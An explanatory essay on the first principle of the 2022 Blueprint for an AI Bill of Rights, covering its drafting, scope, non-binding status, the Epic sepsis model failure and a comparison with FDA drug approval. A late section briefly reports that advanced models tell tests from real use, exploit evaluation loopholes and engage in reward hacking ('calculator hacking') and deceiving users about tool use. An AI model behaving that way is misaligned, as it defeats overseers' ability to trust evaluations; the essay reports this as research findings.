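# "Safe and Effective Systems": the first principle of the 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

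## The Blueprint and the origin of its first principle

The *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) is a white paper in which the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) set out five principles for automated systems that affect people's lives in the United States. Congress created OSTP by statute in 1976 to give the president scientific and technological advice, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (2023) records. OSTP released the Blueprint on 4 October 2022. In an announcement that day three of its officials, Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer, gave each principle a line or so. Slightly shortened, the five are:

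1. Safe and Effective Systems: protection from unsafe or ineffective systems.
2. Algorithmic Discrimination Protections: no discrimination by algorithms, and equitable design and use of systems.
3. Data Privacy: built-in protection from abusive data practices, and a say in how others use data about you.
4. Notice and Explanation: knowledge that an automated system is in use, and of how and why it contributes to outcomes that affect you.
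5. Human Alternatives, Consideration, and Fallback: a way to opt out where appropriate, and access to a person who can quickly deal with problems.

The Blueprint opens with the principles, a paragraph each, and notes on how to apply them. The rest is mostly the technical companion, a handbook for putting the principles into practice. For each principle, it describes the problems that make it necessary, what people should expect of automated systems, and laws and practices that already partly meet those expectations. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Blueprint at OSTP, said at a December 2022 event that the companion exists because businesses, engineers and policymakers had told OSTP they needed practical help in creating new protections (Brookings Institution, *Unpacking the White House Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, 2022). She did not claim that the principles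 were new. OSTP hoped to give them the White House's backing and to move the discussion from principles to practice.

### From a magazine article to a white paper

The project began publicly on 8 October 2021 with an article in the magazine WIRED by Eric Lander, a biologist who was then President Biden's science adviser and the director of OSTP, and Alondra Nelson, a sociologist and OSTP's deputy director for science and society. Lander and Nelson argued that the founding generation had followed the Constitution with a Bill of Rights to protect against the strong new government, and that the country now needed similar protection from the powerful technologies it had built. Most of the failures they described concerned fairness: facial recognition that led to wrongful arrests, a health care algorithm that understated the severity of kidney disease in African Americans, and hiring tools that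 could reject qualified women. They blamed unsuitable data, incomplete audits, and development teams too uniform to foresee problems and fix them before release, or to "kill products that can't be fixed".

Lander and Nelson left the list of rights open for discussion but offered four possibilities. People might have a right to know when and how AI influences a decision that affects their civil rights and liberties. They might also have a right to be free from AI that nobody has carefully audited for accuracy, bias and representative training data. The other two were freedom from pervasive or discriminatory surveillance at home, in the community and at work, and a right to meaningful recourse when an algorithm does harm.

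Three of the four items on the 2021 list have clear counterparts in the Blueprint, under notice, privacy and human fallback. The fourth, freedom from unaudited AI, seems to have split, with the concern about bias going into the second principle and the concern about accuracy into the first. But nothing on the 2021 list amounts to a right to an effective system. Accuracy comes close but is narrower, since a program that correctly predicted a patient's relapse too late for any doctor to act would still pass an audit for accuracy. The first principle also concerns the state of the system itself and treats testing as the way to show that it is safe and effective, whereas the 2021 freedom concerned whether somebody had done an audit.

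In the article, Lander and Nelson suggested that the federal government could enforce the rights by refusing to buy software that failed to respect them, or by requiring its contractors to use technologies that adhered to them. New laws and regulations could fill the gaps, and states could adopt similar practices. They also argued that nobody should be free to make harmful AI, just as nobody should be free to make harmful pharmaceuticals, cars or toys.

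Lander went further the next month at a Stanford University conference on AI. According to TechTarget's *Biden's top science advisor working on AI bill of rights* (2021), he wanted the bill to be enforceable and suggested that this could be done through government procurement, new laws or litigation. He gave the audience "homework", asking which rights belonged in the bill and how developers and governments could make them technically feasible and enforceable. He also denied that the project would limit innovation, saying its ground rules would stop rewarding people who cut corners and reward those who made "safe, effective, fair, equitable products". The first principle later paired the words "safe" and "effective" too, but Lander was using them to describe products and did not list them as a right.

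The consultation had opened on the day of the article with a formal request for information on biometrics, meaning technologies that identify people or infer things about them from their faces, voices, movements or heartbeats. On 10 November, OSTP (2021) announced two online listening sessions on the same subject and six public panels, each with an outside co-host such as the Mozilla Foundation or the Electronic Privacy Information Center. The panels covered consumer rights, criminal justice, equal opportunity, democratic values, social welfare and health care. By OSTP's count, the request drew 130 responses, from firms such as Clearview AI and Palantir as well as civil liberties groups, and the listening sessions drew more than 300 people.

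Nelson's team also held less formal talks that year, as Nelson and Green (2026) discuss in the podcast conversation *Thick Alignment and the Future of AI Governance*. Everyone on the team kept two hours free each Tuesday to speak to anybody who asked, and those who did included rabbis and high school students. The public email address received fewer messages than the team had expected, though Nelson suspected that the White House spam filter had caught many.

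Federal agencies also contributed. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who helped write the Blueprint during 15 months at OSTP, told Hendrix (2022), in *Unpacking the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, that OSTP tried out draft ideas on agencies as it wrote, and that it took time to make everyone in government comfortable with the text. In the White House version of her launch speech, Nelson said that more than 30 agencies, departments and components were involved.

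Some of what OSTP heard directly concerned effectiveness. At the criminal justice panel, speakers doubted the validity of tools such as predictive policing and pretrial risk assessment, and warned that people tend to defer to automated systems even when the systems may be inaccurate. In OSTP's summary, panellists on equal opportunity wanted any assessment of a technology to cover whether it was "genuinely helpful in solving an identified problem". They also wanted systems validated where people use them, and outside audits to check that they stay valid. These requests are much closer to the eventual principle than anything on the 2021 list. However, OSTP did not trace particular principles to comments, so the panels are at most a likely source.

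### Why it comes first

The drafters agreed that, at its simplest, the principle means systems should work. "First, the systems you use should work," Nelson said in the launch speech, and immediately added "safe and effective". A week later, Venkatasubramanian began his summary of the five principles with "Technology should work", adding that it was in some sense surprising that anyone had to say so. Friedler used nearly the same phrase at Brookings that December.

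Nelson came closest to explaining the order of the list more than three years later, in her conversation with Green. She said the document "really starts with the outcome". In her view, safe and effective systems are the most basic thing people should want, and the policy and technical questions are about how to get there. She tied this to the pandemic, when, as she saw it, officials and scientists explained vaccines in their own language and failed to address what worried the public. On this account, the principle comes first because it is what a reader with no knowledge of AI would demand first.

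This recollection is rather general, but it fits the logic of the list, since there is little point in explaining the output of a system that does not work, or in distributing its errors equitably. However, OSTP described the principles as overlapping backstops against harm and did not rank them. It meant a failure under any one of them to count.

The same idea was circulating among researchers. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), a conference paper from June of that year, argued that policy debates tend to skip the question of whether an AI system works or provides any benefit. It sorted a set of failures into types and concluded that attention to functionality is a necessary first step in protecting communities from algorithmic harm. The drafters' own accounts do not mention the paper. It shows only that the idea was available a few months before the Blueprint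 appeared.

### Which systems it covers

OSTP used the same two-part test to set the scope of all five principles. A system is covered if it is automated and could "meaningfully impact" the rights or opportunities of people in the United States, or their access to critical resources and services.

The first part is very broad. An automated system is "any system, software, or process that uses computation", in whole or in part, to settle an outcome, to make a decision or help someone else make it, to guide how officials carry out a policy, to gather data, or to deal with people or communities in any other way. The definition covers machine learning, ordinary statistics and simpler data processing. OSTP excluded only what it called passive computing infrastructure, such as web hosting, networking and data storage, which does not influence decisions or collect observations.

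The second part of the test narrows the Blueprint's scope. "Rights" means civil rights, civil liberties and privacy, in dealings with both public and private bodies. "Opportunities" means equal chances in education, housing, credit, employment and other programmes. "Critical resources and services" include health care, financial services, safety, social services and government benefits. An appendix gives examples ranging from tenant screening and plagiarism detection to signature matching for ballots and electrical grid controls. OSTP asked that harm to communities count alongside harm to individuals, and that safeguards be proportionate to the harm or risk of harm. It set no threshold for "meaningfully", so much depends on the judgement of whoever applies the test.

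The drafters deliberately avoided defining AI. Venkatasubramanian told Hendrix that such definitions invite evasion, because a vendor can call logistic regression, a standard statistical method, AI when that helps to sell a product and stop calling it AI when people ask questions. He had watched a similar dispute over the word "biometrics" during the consultation, and he thought the European Union had made a mistake by trying to define AI in its legislation. In his view, the legitimate question for a government is who is getting hurt. In Brown University's *Brown computer scientist aims to protect people in an age of artificial intelligence* (2022), he said that a spreadsheet whose score keeps someone in detention before trial is as bad as a sophisticated AI system that does the same.

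### Legal standing

A white paper sets out analysis and recommendations. Unlike three other federal instruments, it is not binding.

A statute is an act of Congress, and it can bind private companies and citizens as well as the government. An executive order comes from the president. According to the Library of Congress' *Executive Orders* (2012), such orders are generally directed at government officials and agencies, and they can have the force of law without going through Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders* adds that they have this force only if the president is using a power he holds. An OMB memorandum is an instruction to federal agencies from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees their spending and management. Agencies must follow it, but it usually affects private companies only indirectly, for instance through the terms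 of a government contract.

OSTP has no comparable authority over agencies or companies. "We don't make laws. We don't make regulations," Venkatasubramanian told Hendrix, adding that OSTP staff needed lawyers present even to talk to regulators.

According to a legal disclaimer on its second page, the Blueprint "is non-binding and does not constitute U.S. government policy". It does not change any existing statute, regulation or policy, or direct how anyone should interpret one, and neither the public nor federal agencies have to comply with it. It does not determine the position the United States will take in international negotiations. It also does not create "any legal right, benefit, or defense" enforceable in court against the government, its officials or anyone else. Following the principles does not guarantee compliance with the law, because existing law may require something different.

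In the disclaimer, OSTP also stated that the principles do not prohibit or limit any lawful activity of a government agency, expressly including law enforcement, national security and intelligence activities. It accepted that, to protect sources and methods, law enforcement agencies may have to adjust or withhold notice that a system is in use. For national security and defence, it called for "alternative, compatible safeguards" under existing policies, such as the Defense Department's ethical principles for AI, and said that the Blueprint could inform how agencies carry those out "where feasible". Even where the principles do not apply, agencies remain subject to judicial, privacy and civil liberties oversight and to existing rules on automated systems, including Executive Order 13960 of December 2020 on trustworthy AI in the federal government.

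Some of the Blueprint's protections were already law when it appeared, including safety requirements for medical devices and civil rights statutes. OSTP acknowledged that others would need new laws or policies, and offered the document for voluntary use in the meantime. Nelson and colleagues suggested that project managers could use it as a checklist while building a product, that policymakers could write its measures into law, and that parents could take its questions to school administrators.

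## What the principle asks for, before and after deployment

The technical companion breaks the principle into ten expectations that together cover a system from design to retirement. In the White House text, OSTP specifies who has to act only in the expectations on oversight and reporting, which it assigns to whoever is responsible for developing or using the system. That description fits both a company that sells a program and an organisation that buys it, and OSTP did not divide the work between them.

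The first case OSTP cited under the principle shows why the division matters. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. More than half of US hospitals use records software from Epic Systems. In 2018 the company released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Researchers at the University of Michigan checked the model against records of 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at their own hospital in 2018 and 2019, and published the results in JAMA Internal Medicine in 2021.

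Epic had reported an "area under the curve" of 0.76 to 0.83. This measure is the probability that the model scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers found 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. At the threshold they studied, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. It raised an alert in 18% of hospital stays, and only 12% of those alerts were correct.

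### Before deployment

OSTP first wanted developers to consult the communities a system would affect, as well as experts in the subject, the sector and civil rights, mostly before launch or any large change. Developers should record the concerns raised and reconsider the system in light of them. Companies may keep pre-launch consultations confidential. OSTP did not say how many people to consult, or how strong an objection has to be before it changes a design. For the sepsis model, the obvious people to consult were the nurses who would receive the alerts and the doctors who knew how hospitals record sepsis.

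The principle also expects data to be relevant, accurate and representative of the task. A historical link with the outcome is not enough to make data relevant, and the use of each source needs a documented justification. OSTP asked for particular care over the label, the outcome that a system learns to predict. The sepsis model first went wrong with its label. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained that Epic had counted as sepsis whatever hospitals billed as sepsis, although billing practice varies. Epic had also dated the onset of illness from the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would notice sepsis, which they sometimes miss. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that the first version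 even used antibiotics as an input. A review of the label during development could have caught all these problems.

OSTP also wanted developers to track derived data, meaning data produced by other algorithms, because it can create feedback loops. Sensitive data, such as criminal records, needs extra oversight when somebody reuses it in a new setting. The reuse must be lawful, and its benefits to the people affected must outweigh the risks, but OSTP did not say who should judge whether they do.

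Testing should then take place in conditions as close as possible to real use. It should cover both the software and the people who operate it or review its output, and a new deployment may need new tests if conditions differ. OSTP set no sample size or error rate, and did not say whether the seller or the buyer should run the tests. The sepsis model is a good argument for testing at every site. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside studies of the first version found areas under the curve from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A hospital could not tell from Epic's own figures where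 in that range it would fall, but a trial there before the alerts went live could have shown it.

Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, later ran such a trial before deciding whether to use a newer version of the model. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model scored patients during 198,494 hospital visits in 2024, while the group hid the scores from clinicians.

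After testing, OSTP wanted the system compared with the existing procedure, with human performance as the minimum the algorithm must meet before launch and throughout its use. The Michigan results look bad on this measure. Healthcare Innovation reported that 60% of the patients the model missed received timely antibiotics anyway. Combined with the study's other figures, this means that doctors treated about two-thirds of sepsis patients in time, while the model flagged one-third. Of the roughly 870 patients whom doctors did not treat in time, the model flagged 183. The standard fits awkwardly here, though, because the model assists doctors rather than replacing them. A tool that found fewer cases than doctors could still be worth having if it found different ones. For such tools, the useful comparison is between staff with the system and staff without it, but OSTP did not spell this out.

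Risk identification should cover deliberate misuse and risks to people who never use the system themselves, such as hospital patients whose sepsis alerts go to staff. Risks should then be assessed, with measurements where possible, and mitigated in proportion to their impact. OSTP offered no scale for judging the impact or how much mitigation it warrants, but it did set two firm limits. Nobody should develop or use a system intended to violate other people's safety, and a system that does so unintentionally should stay out of use until somebody can mitigate the risk. In the sepsis case, the foreseeable risk was alert fatigue, because staff who get seven false alarms for every true one may stop responding to any of them.

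OSTP listed a decision not to deploy among the possible outcomes of testing, but named no result that would require it. A hospital that had measured 0.63 in its own trial could still have switched on the alerts without contradicting any figure in the Blueprint.

### After deployment

Monitoring should continue for as long as the system is in use. It includes continuous checks of performance and harm, recalibration or retraining when conditions change, human checks on any automated monitoring, and a way to return to an earlier version that worked. OSTP asked for tests of a system's actual accuracy, "not just a human operator's determination" of it. This is relevant to the sepsis model because a model that echoes clinicians will look accurate when clinicians judge it. The Michigan researchers had more than 2,500 sepsis cases from less than a year of records, so a large hospital that checked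 alerts against a clinical definition could have found the problem within months. Performance must not fall below an "acceptable level", but apart from the human baseline, OSTP did not define that level.

The Blueprint says that specific people or bodies should be responsible for this work, and that they should be senior enough to decide quickly on money, incidents and withdrawal. The organisation should set out its procedures before launch, and an independent ethics review may be appropriate "in some cases", which OSTP did not list. OSTP also did not explain how responsibility works when two organisations share control. Epic designs its model, but each customer chooses its own alert threshold, according to Becker's Hospital Review. A responsible person at a hospital could have turned the alerts off or raised the threshold, which reduces false alarms but misses more cases, but could not have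 replaced the label the model was trained on.

OSTP wanted researchers, journalists, ethics boards, inspectors general and outside auditors to evaluate systems independently, with timely and unfiltered access to the version that is ready for deployment. Nobody should be able to revoke that access without "reasonable and verified justification", though OSTP did not say who would verify it. Access must also be consistent with intellectual property law, which could be a large exception for a proprietary model. Independent evaluation did catch the sepsis failure, but about three years after release, and the evaluators worked at a hospital that already had the scores and patient records. Outside evaluation is still patchy. Researchers at Northwell Health, a New York hospital group, reviewed 22 outside validation studies of Epic's prediction tools published between 2018 and August 2025, and said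 nobody had evaluated the tools systematically before (TechTarget).

Finally, the principle asks developers and users to publish regularly updated reports in plain language and machine-readable form. These should cover the system's goals, its data and the gaps in them, concerns raised in consultation, error rates overall and by demographic group, and the results of monitoring and outside evaluation. OSTP did not specify who should receive the reports, a timetable for them, or a penalty for failing to publish. Epic gave an accuracy range in an information sheet, but buyers would also have learned about the billing codes from a report that justified each data source.

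### The sepsis model since 2021

Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the Michigan findings. Singh said that the two sides defined sepsis and its onset differently, and that Epic's definition was not the one that mattered to hospitals or patients. He did not accuse the company of miscalculating. Epic says it began work on a replacement in February 2021, before the study appeared. In 2022 it released the second version, which used a different statistical method and could be tuned to a hospital's own records.

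That version performed better in a study by Wong and colleagues of 227,091 visits at four health systems, with areas under the curve between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original at the same sites. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of alerts were correct. That threshold ranged from a score of 14 at one system to 37 at another, and the researchers advise every hospital to validate the model locally. They did not measure whether using the model saves lives.

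In August 2025, four years after the study, Epic reported that more than 100 organisations were still using the old version, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals had the new one. The principle allows for removing a system from use, but many hospitals had kept the old version despite published evidence of its failure and a better product from the same company.

### Why not working is a harm

OSTP's other five cases cover failures to work, misuse and bad data:

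- Failure to work: a platform's automated moderation silenced Black people who quoted racist messages in order to criticise them.
- Failure to work: cameras in delivery vans penalised drivers when other cars cut them off, which cost drivers bonuses.
- Misuse: stalkers used a device for finding lost items to track their victims.
- Misuse: apps that make fake nude images of real people spread rapidly, though here the harm is what the product is for.
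- Bad data: a policing algorithm, fed with past arrests and its own predictions, kept sending officers to the same neighbourhoods.

Raji and colleagues argue that ineffectiveness is a harm in its own right, though a less obvious one than the danger of a stalking device. People can weigh a working product's benefits against its harms, but a product that doesn't work still harms somebody and has no benefits to weigh. In Michigan, a state system called MIDAS falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases of unemployment benefit fraud, though nobody had misused it. Brian Russell, one of the people it accused, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him.

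A system can also satisfy other safeguards and still be useless. For example, a hiring tool that chose applicants at random would do well on an audit focused on whether protected groups pass at similar rates. Raji and colleagues note that audits of AI hiring tools concentrate on this question and rarely cover whether anyone has validated the product.

"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" draws on 283 reported failures from 2012 to 2021 and identifies four broad types: impossible tasks, engineering failures, failures that appear only after deployment, and false or misleading claims about what a product can do. It classes the sepsis model as an engineering failure because testing before deployment may have been insufficient. Impossible tasks are harder for the principle to address. Testing cannot make it possible to read criminality from a face, and a developer who followed OSTP's steps in good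 faith might spend a lot of money before finding that out.

### No threshold, and no single intended use

The principle requires systems to be safe and effective "based on their intended use", but OSTP did not say how safe or how effective. Before the Blueprint appeared, Raji and colleagues had found that fitness for intended use was an incomplete definition of a working product, since some intended uses are impossible. Defining a working product as one that meets the seller's claims is no better, because the seller may claim too little to solve the problem. A definition based on the expectations of everyone with a stake in the system brings in so many ethical questions that it no longer covers performance alone.

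The drafters thought each sector should write its own standards. OSTP described the expectations as a blueprint for further technical standards "tailored for particular sectors and contexts". Venkatasubramanian told Hendrix that writing specific guidelines requires understanding what happens inside each agency or sector, and he called the document a start. In the same interview, Alex Engler, who studies algorithms and policy at the Brookings Institution, argued that sector regulators can deal with people and software together. In property valuation, for example, he said a regulator can set rules for automated estimates and also review how human appraisers are licensed. He admitted that this approach leaves gaps where no agency takes up the work, and named insurance, access to higher education and law enforcement.

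Setting thresholds sector by sector is reasonable, because an error rate that is tolerable for film recommendations would be unacceptable in a hospital. But even in medicine, clinicians and researchers have not agreed on what a sepsis model should predict. Dutta and colleagues scored the same model against three established definitions of sepsis. The area under the curve was 0.94 with the definition used for hospital quality reporting, 0.85 with the one used for public health surveillance, and 0.89 with the third. A sector therefore has to agree on the outcome before a threshold means much.

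The answer is weaker for general-purpose models, which can write code, draft a legal argument and discuss a patient's symptoms. They belong to no single sector and have no single intended use to test against. Oesterling, Bhalla and colleagues (2024), in *Operationalizing the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a guide that Venkatasubramanian co-wrote, tell developers of generative systems to consider all the potential uses before deployment, which nobody can do literally. More practically, they recommend standardised outside tests that let buyers compare products, and published lists of a model's known factual errors. They concede that such models' tendency to present false information as fact remains unsolved. It might work for model makers to test for hazards common to many uses and for product makers to test each product in its setting, but OSTP did not propose any such division.

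OSTP published the Blueprint eight weeks before ChatGPT appeared and made the problem obvious. In 2023 a reader in the effective altruism community, much of which is concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, checked which policies against such risks the document might support. The reader, who was new to AI governance, judged this principle by far the most adaptable of the five and found that the document as a whole seemed to support government regulation, internal safeguards and audits, but offered almost nothing on licensing developers or controlling hardware. The reader also noticed that the Blueprint's list of examples left out systems like GPT, even though its definition of an automated system would cover them, and suspected that OSTP had omitted them on purpose. That seems doubtful, because the principle's own cases include fake nude images made with generative AI. A simpler explanation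 is that OSTP was thinking about systems built for a single task.

### How well tests now predict use

The emphasis on testing before deployment makes sense only if test results predict how a system behaves afterwards. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) sets out three conditions. The test must be large enough to tell a real difference from noise, its inputs must represent those the system will receive in use, and good results must carry over to cases outside the test. Epic's early figures did not meet the second condition, since they did not hold at other hospitals.

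Advanced general-purpose models have made it harder to meet the last condition. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, found that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. They also found that AI companies' safety frameworks, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power, typically have no explicit quantitative risk thresholds, so the gap that OSTP left in 2022 remains at the companies with the most capable systems. OSTP also asked for tests of the people around a system, but according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), most assessments test a model in isolation. Apart from basic red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke failures, few involve representative numbers of people.

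The best evidence that realistic conditions make pre-release tests more predictive comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about the use of tools, and compared the rates with those after release. For types of prohibited content whose frequency changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted a rise or fall 92% of the time. The company's usual test, which uses prompts that had caused trouble before, was little better than chance, at 54%.

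The method needs conversations from an earlier deployment, so it cannot help with the first product of its kind. Public collections of chats gave outsiders weaker but still useful predictions, which matters for independent evaluation. For GPT-5.4, the only model whose rates the researchers forecast before looking at the outcome, the simulation did no better overall than assuming the rates would not change. Its largest error was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking, in which a model games the measure that training rewards. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between the simulated and real environments, which better engineering might reduce.

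Some changes happen only after release, no matter how good the simulation is. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) lists shifts in the incoming data, users adapting to a system's output, and unintended uses. OpenAI found the error in its calculator-hacking forecast by repeating the same measurements on live traffic, which is roughly what OSTP meant by ongoing monitoring.

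## How far the principle follows drug regulation

Under US drug law, a new drug must meet the standard of "safe and effective" before anyone may sell it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges whether the maker's evidence is good enough. Congress added the safety and effectiveness requirements 24 years apart, each after a disaster.

### What the words mean for a drug

At first, federal law mostly regulated drug labels. Under the Food and Drugs Act of 1906, the government could punish a seller for misdescribing a product, but only once it was on the market. In *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*, the physician Emilia Javorsky gives the example of Clark Stanley's Snake Oil Liniment, which Stanley promoted at the Chicago World's Fair of 1893. Government chemists tested it in 1916 and found mostly mineral oil, and Stanley paid a $20 fine.

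In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company released a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for strep throat. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) reports that the company had checked its flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity. The medicine contained diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze, and killed more than 100 people. The next year Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required makers to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. They could then sell it unless the FDA objected, normally within 60 days.

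Thalidomide, a sedative that doctors in many countries also gave for morning sickness, led to the second change. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, refused to clear it because the company had not shown that it was safe. Abroad, the drug caused severe physical defects in at least 10,000 children. In 1962 the Kefauver-Harris amendments required makers to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and to get FDA approval before selling it. The proof of effectiveness was the main addition, even though the problem with thalidomide had been its safety.

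The statute requires "substantial evidence" that a drug will do what its maker claims under the conditions of use on its proposed label. It defines this as "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts, including trials in patients. A controlled trial compares people who take the drug with people who take something else or nothing, so researchers can separate the drug's effect from recoveries that would have happened anyway. The FDA long interpreted the plural "investigations" as requiring at least two trials, but since 1997 the law has allowed it to accept one trial with confirmatory evidence.

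The burden of proof is on the drug's maker. If the evidence is missing or inconclusive, the FDA must refuse approval, even if nobody has shown that the drug does harm. The agency judges safety by weighing risks against benefits, so a cancer drug may have side effects that would rule out a headache pill.

The FDA approves a drug for a stated use. Doctors may prescribe it for other purposes, but the maker may not promote it for them. Once the drug is on sale, the maker must report serious and unexpected side effects to the FDA within 15 days of learning about them. The government can withdraw approval if new evidence undermines the case for safety or effectiveness, usually after offering the maker a hearing, and can suspend approval immediately if the danger is imminent. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), a study by the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the technology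 industry, found that the agency's ability to act drops significantly once a product is on the market.

Medical devices face a looser standard than drugs, a "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness. The riskiest devices generally need premarket approval, while makers of many moderate-risk devices only have to show that their product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale.

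### The principle beside the drug standard

| | New drugs | The principle |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to make the case | The maker | Whoever develops or uses the system |
| What counts as proof | Adequate and well-controlled trials | Tests in realistic conditions, with no set size or design |
| What the product has to beat | Often only a placebo | The existing procedure, with human performance as a minimum |
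| Who decides | The FDA | In effect, the organisation that wants to launch the system |
| What happens without proof | The maker may not sell the drug | Not deploying is one option, but there is no penalty for going ahead |
| What follows release | Compulsory reports of side effects, and possible withdrawal of approval | Voluntary monitoring, public reports and removal from use |

The biggest difference from drug regulation is that the principle names no regulator to approve or reject automated systems. An inconclusive trial keeps a drug off the market, but if tests of an automated system are inconclusive, an organisation that has usually already spent money on the system decides whether to use it.

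The two standards also require different kinds of proof. A drug maker has to show an effect on patients, or at least on a measure that reasonably predicts one. OSTP asked for realistic tests, but not a controlled trial. The sepsis studies mostly measured accuracy, which does not show that patients did better.

On paper, the principle is stricter than drug law in one respect, because drug law does not generally require a new drug to beat or even match existing treatment. Javorsky writes that companies must show their drugs to be equivalent or superior to others on the market, but the statute does not require this. A trial against a placebo can be enough, although researchers often compare a new drug with an existing one when leaving patients untreated would be unethical. The rule for moderate-risk devices is closer to the principle because it requires comparison with an older product, though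 that product is another device rather than a human doing the job.

One good reason to be stricter with automated systems than with drugs is that people subject to an automated system may be unable to refuse it. A doctor and patient can choose a drug that works less well on average if the patient cannot tolerate the alternative, but a defendant cannot ask for a different risk score. The AI Now Institute similarly distinguishes the "users" of AI, who buy it, from its "subjects", the people they use it on, who often have much less power. If subjects cannot refuse a system, it seems fair to ask that it at least do no worse than what it replaced. The Blueprint is not binding, though, so nobody has to meet this standard.

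### Whether the echo was deliberate

The drafters certainly had medicine in mind, among other things. When Lander and Nelson drew a comparison with other harmful products in 2021, they included pharmaceuticals and medical devices. They did not use the phrase "safe and effective", and their point was about harm rather than approval. Two of their other examples, cars and children's toys, go on sale in the United States without a regulator approving each model.

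In the technical companion, OSTP illustrates the principle with motor vehicles. It argues that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's standards and independent evaluation help keep vehicles safe without limiting manufacturers' ability to innovate. Unlike the FDA with new drugs, the agency does not approve a model before sale. It writes binding safety standards, and manufacturers certify that their own vehicles comply. The agency then tests some vehicles, investigates defects and can order recalls. The principle is closer to this system than to drug law because the maker judges its own product first, but car makers have legal standards to certify against, while OSTP supplied none for automated systems.

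Nelson's later statements suggest the same. In *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum on Innovation*, Nelson (2023) put "safe and effective for everyone" first among seven points on which she saw a growing consensus. To show that regulation can encourage innovation, she cited catalytic converters under the Clean Air Act, wastewater treatment under the Clean Water Act and quieter aircraft under federal aviation rules, but did not mention drugs.

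Nelson discussed the FDA more directly in a conversation with the editor of the medical journal JAMA, which Suran and Hswen published in December 2023 as *How Do Policymakers Regulate AI and Accommodate Innovation in Research and Medicine?* She noted that once the FDA designates something a medical device, a whole set of laws and procedures applies to it, and asked whether a large language model would count as one. She suggested thinking less about the particular device and more about the outcome, which was for a tool "to be safe, to be proven effective" and to have some transparency. She also said the Blueprint asks for systems to be effective and tested, but did not say that it took this from the FDA.

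Nobody involved appears to have said that the phrase "safe and effective" came from drug law. It may well have, since officials used it about vaccines throughout the pandemic, but Nelson's remarks to Green about vaccines concerned communication with the public, not how the FDA weighs evidence. The safest reading is that OSTP used a familiar phrase without the legal rules behind it.

### Should a regulator approve AI?

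Others have also wanted AI to go through an approval process like the one for drugs. Salvador calls this approval regulation, under which a firm may not market a product, or in some cases even develop it, until a regulator approves it based on experiments that demonstrate its safety. The lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed "An FDA for Algorithms" years before the Blueprint. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability, with specific tests before deployment and independent audits.

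The main argument for requiring approval is that it gives companies a stronger incentive to comply. The AI Now Institute argues that a large technology company can treat a fine as a business expense, but a drug company cannot ignore a regulator that decides whether it can sell its products. Javorsky adds that testing is expensive, so a company that tests voluntarily is at a disadvantage against rivals that do not. Requiring every company to test removes that disadvantage.

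Drug approval also produces knowledge. Amy Kapczynski, a law professor who advised the AI Now project, argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. The institute thinks people similarly know little about AI, particularly its effectiveness, because policymakers have concentrated on harms and rarely made developers prove the benefits. It suggests that requiring this proof could threaten the existence of some applications.

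Another argument is that harm is hard to undo after release. Javorsky asks how anyone could recall bytes. Nobody can recall a model whose weights are public, but companies run many of the most capable models on their own servers, and those can be withdrawn. In June 2026, the US government used export controls to force Anthropic to remove two of its models from public access. Withdrawing a model does not reverse what users have already done with it.

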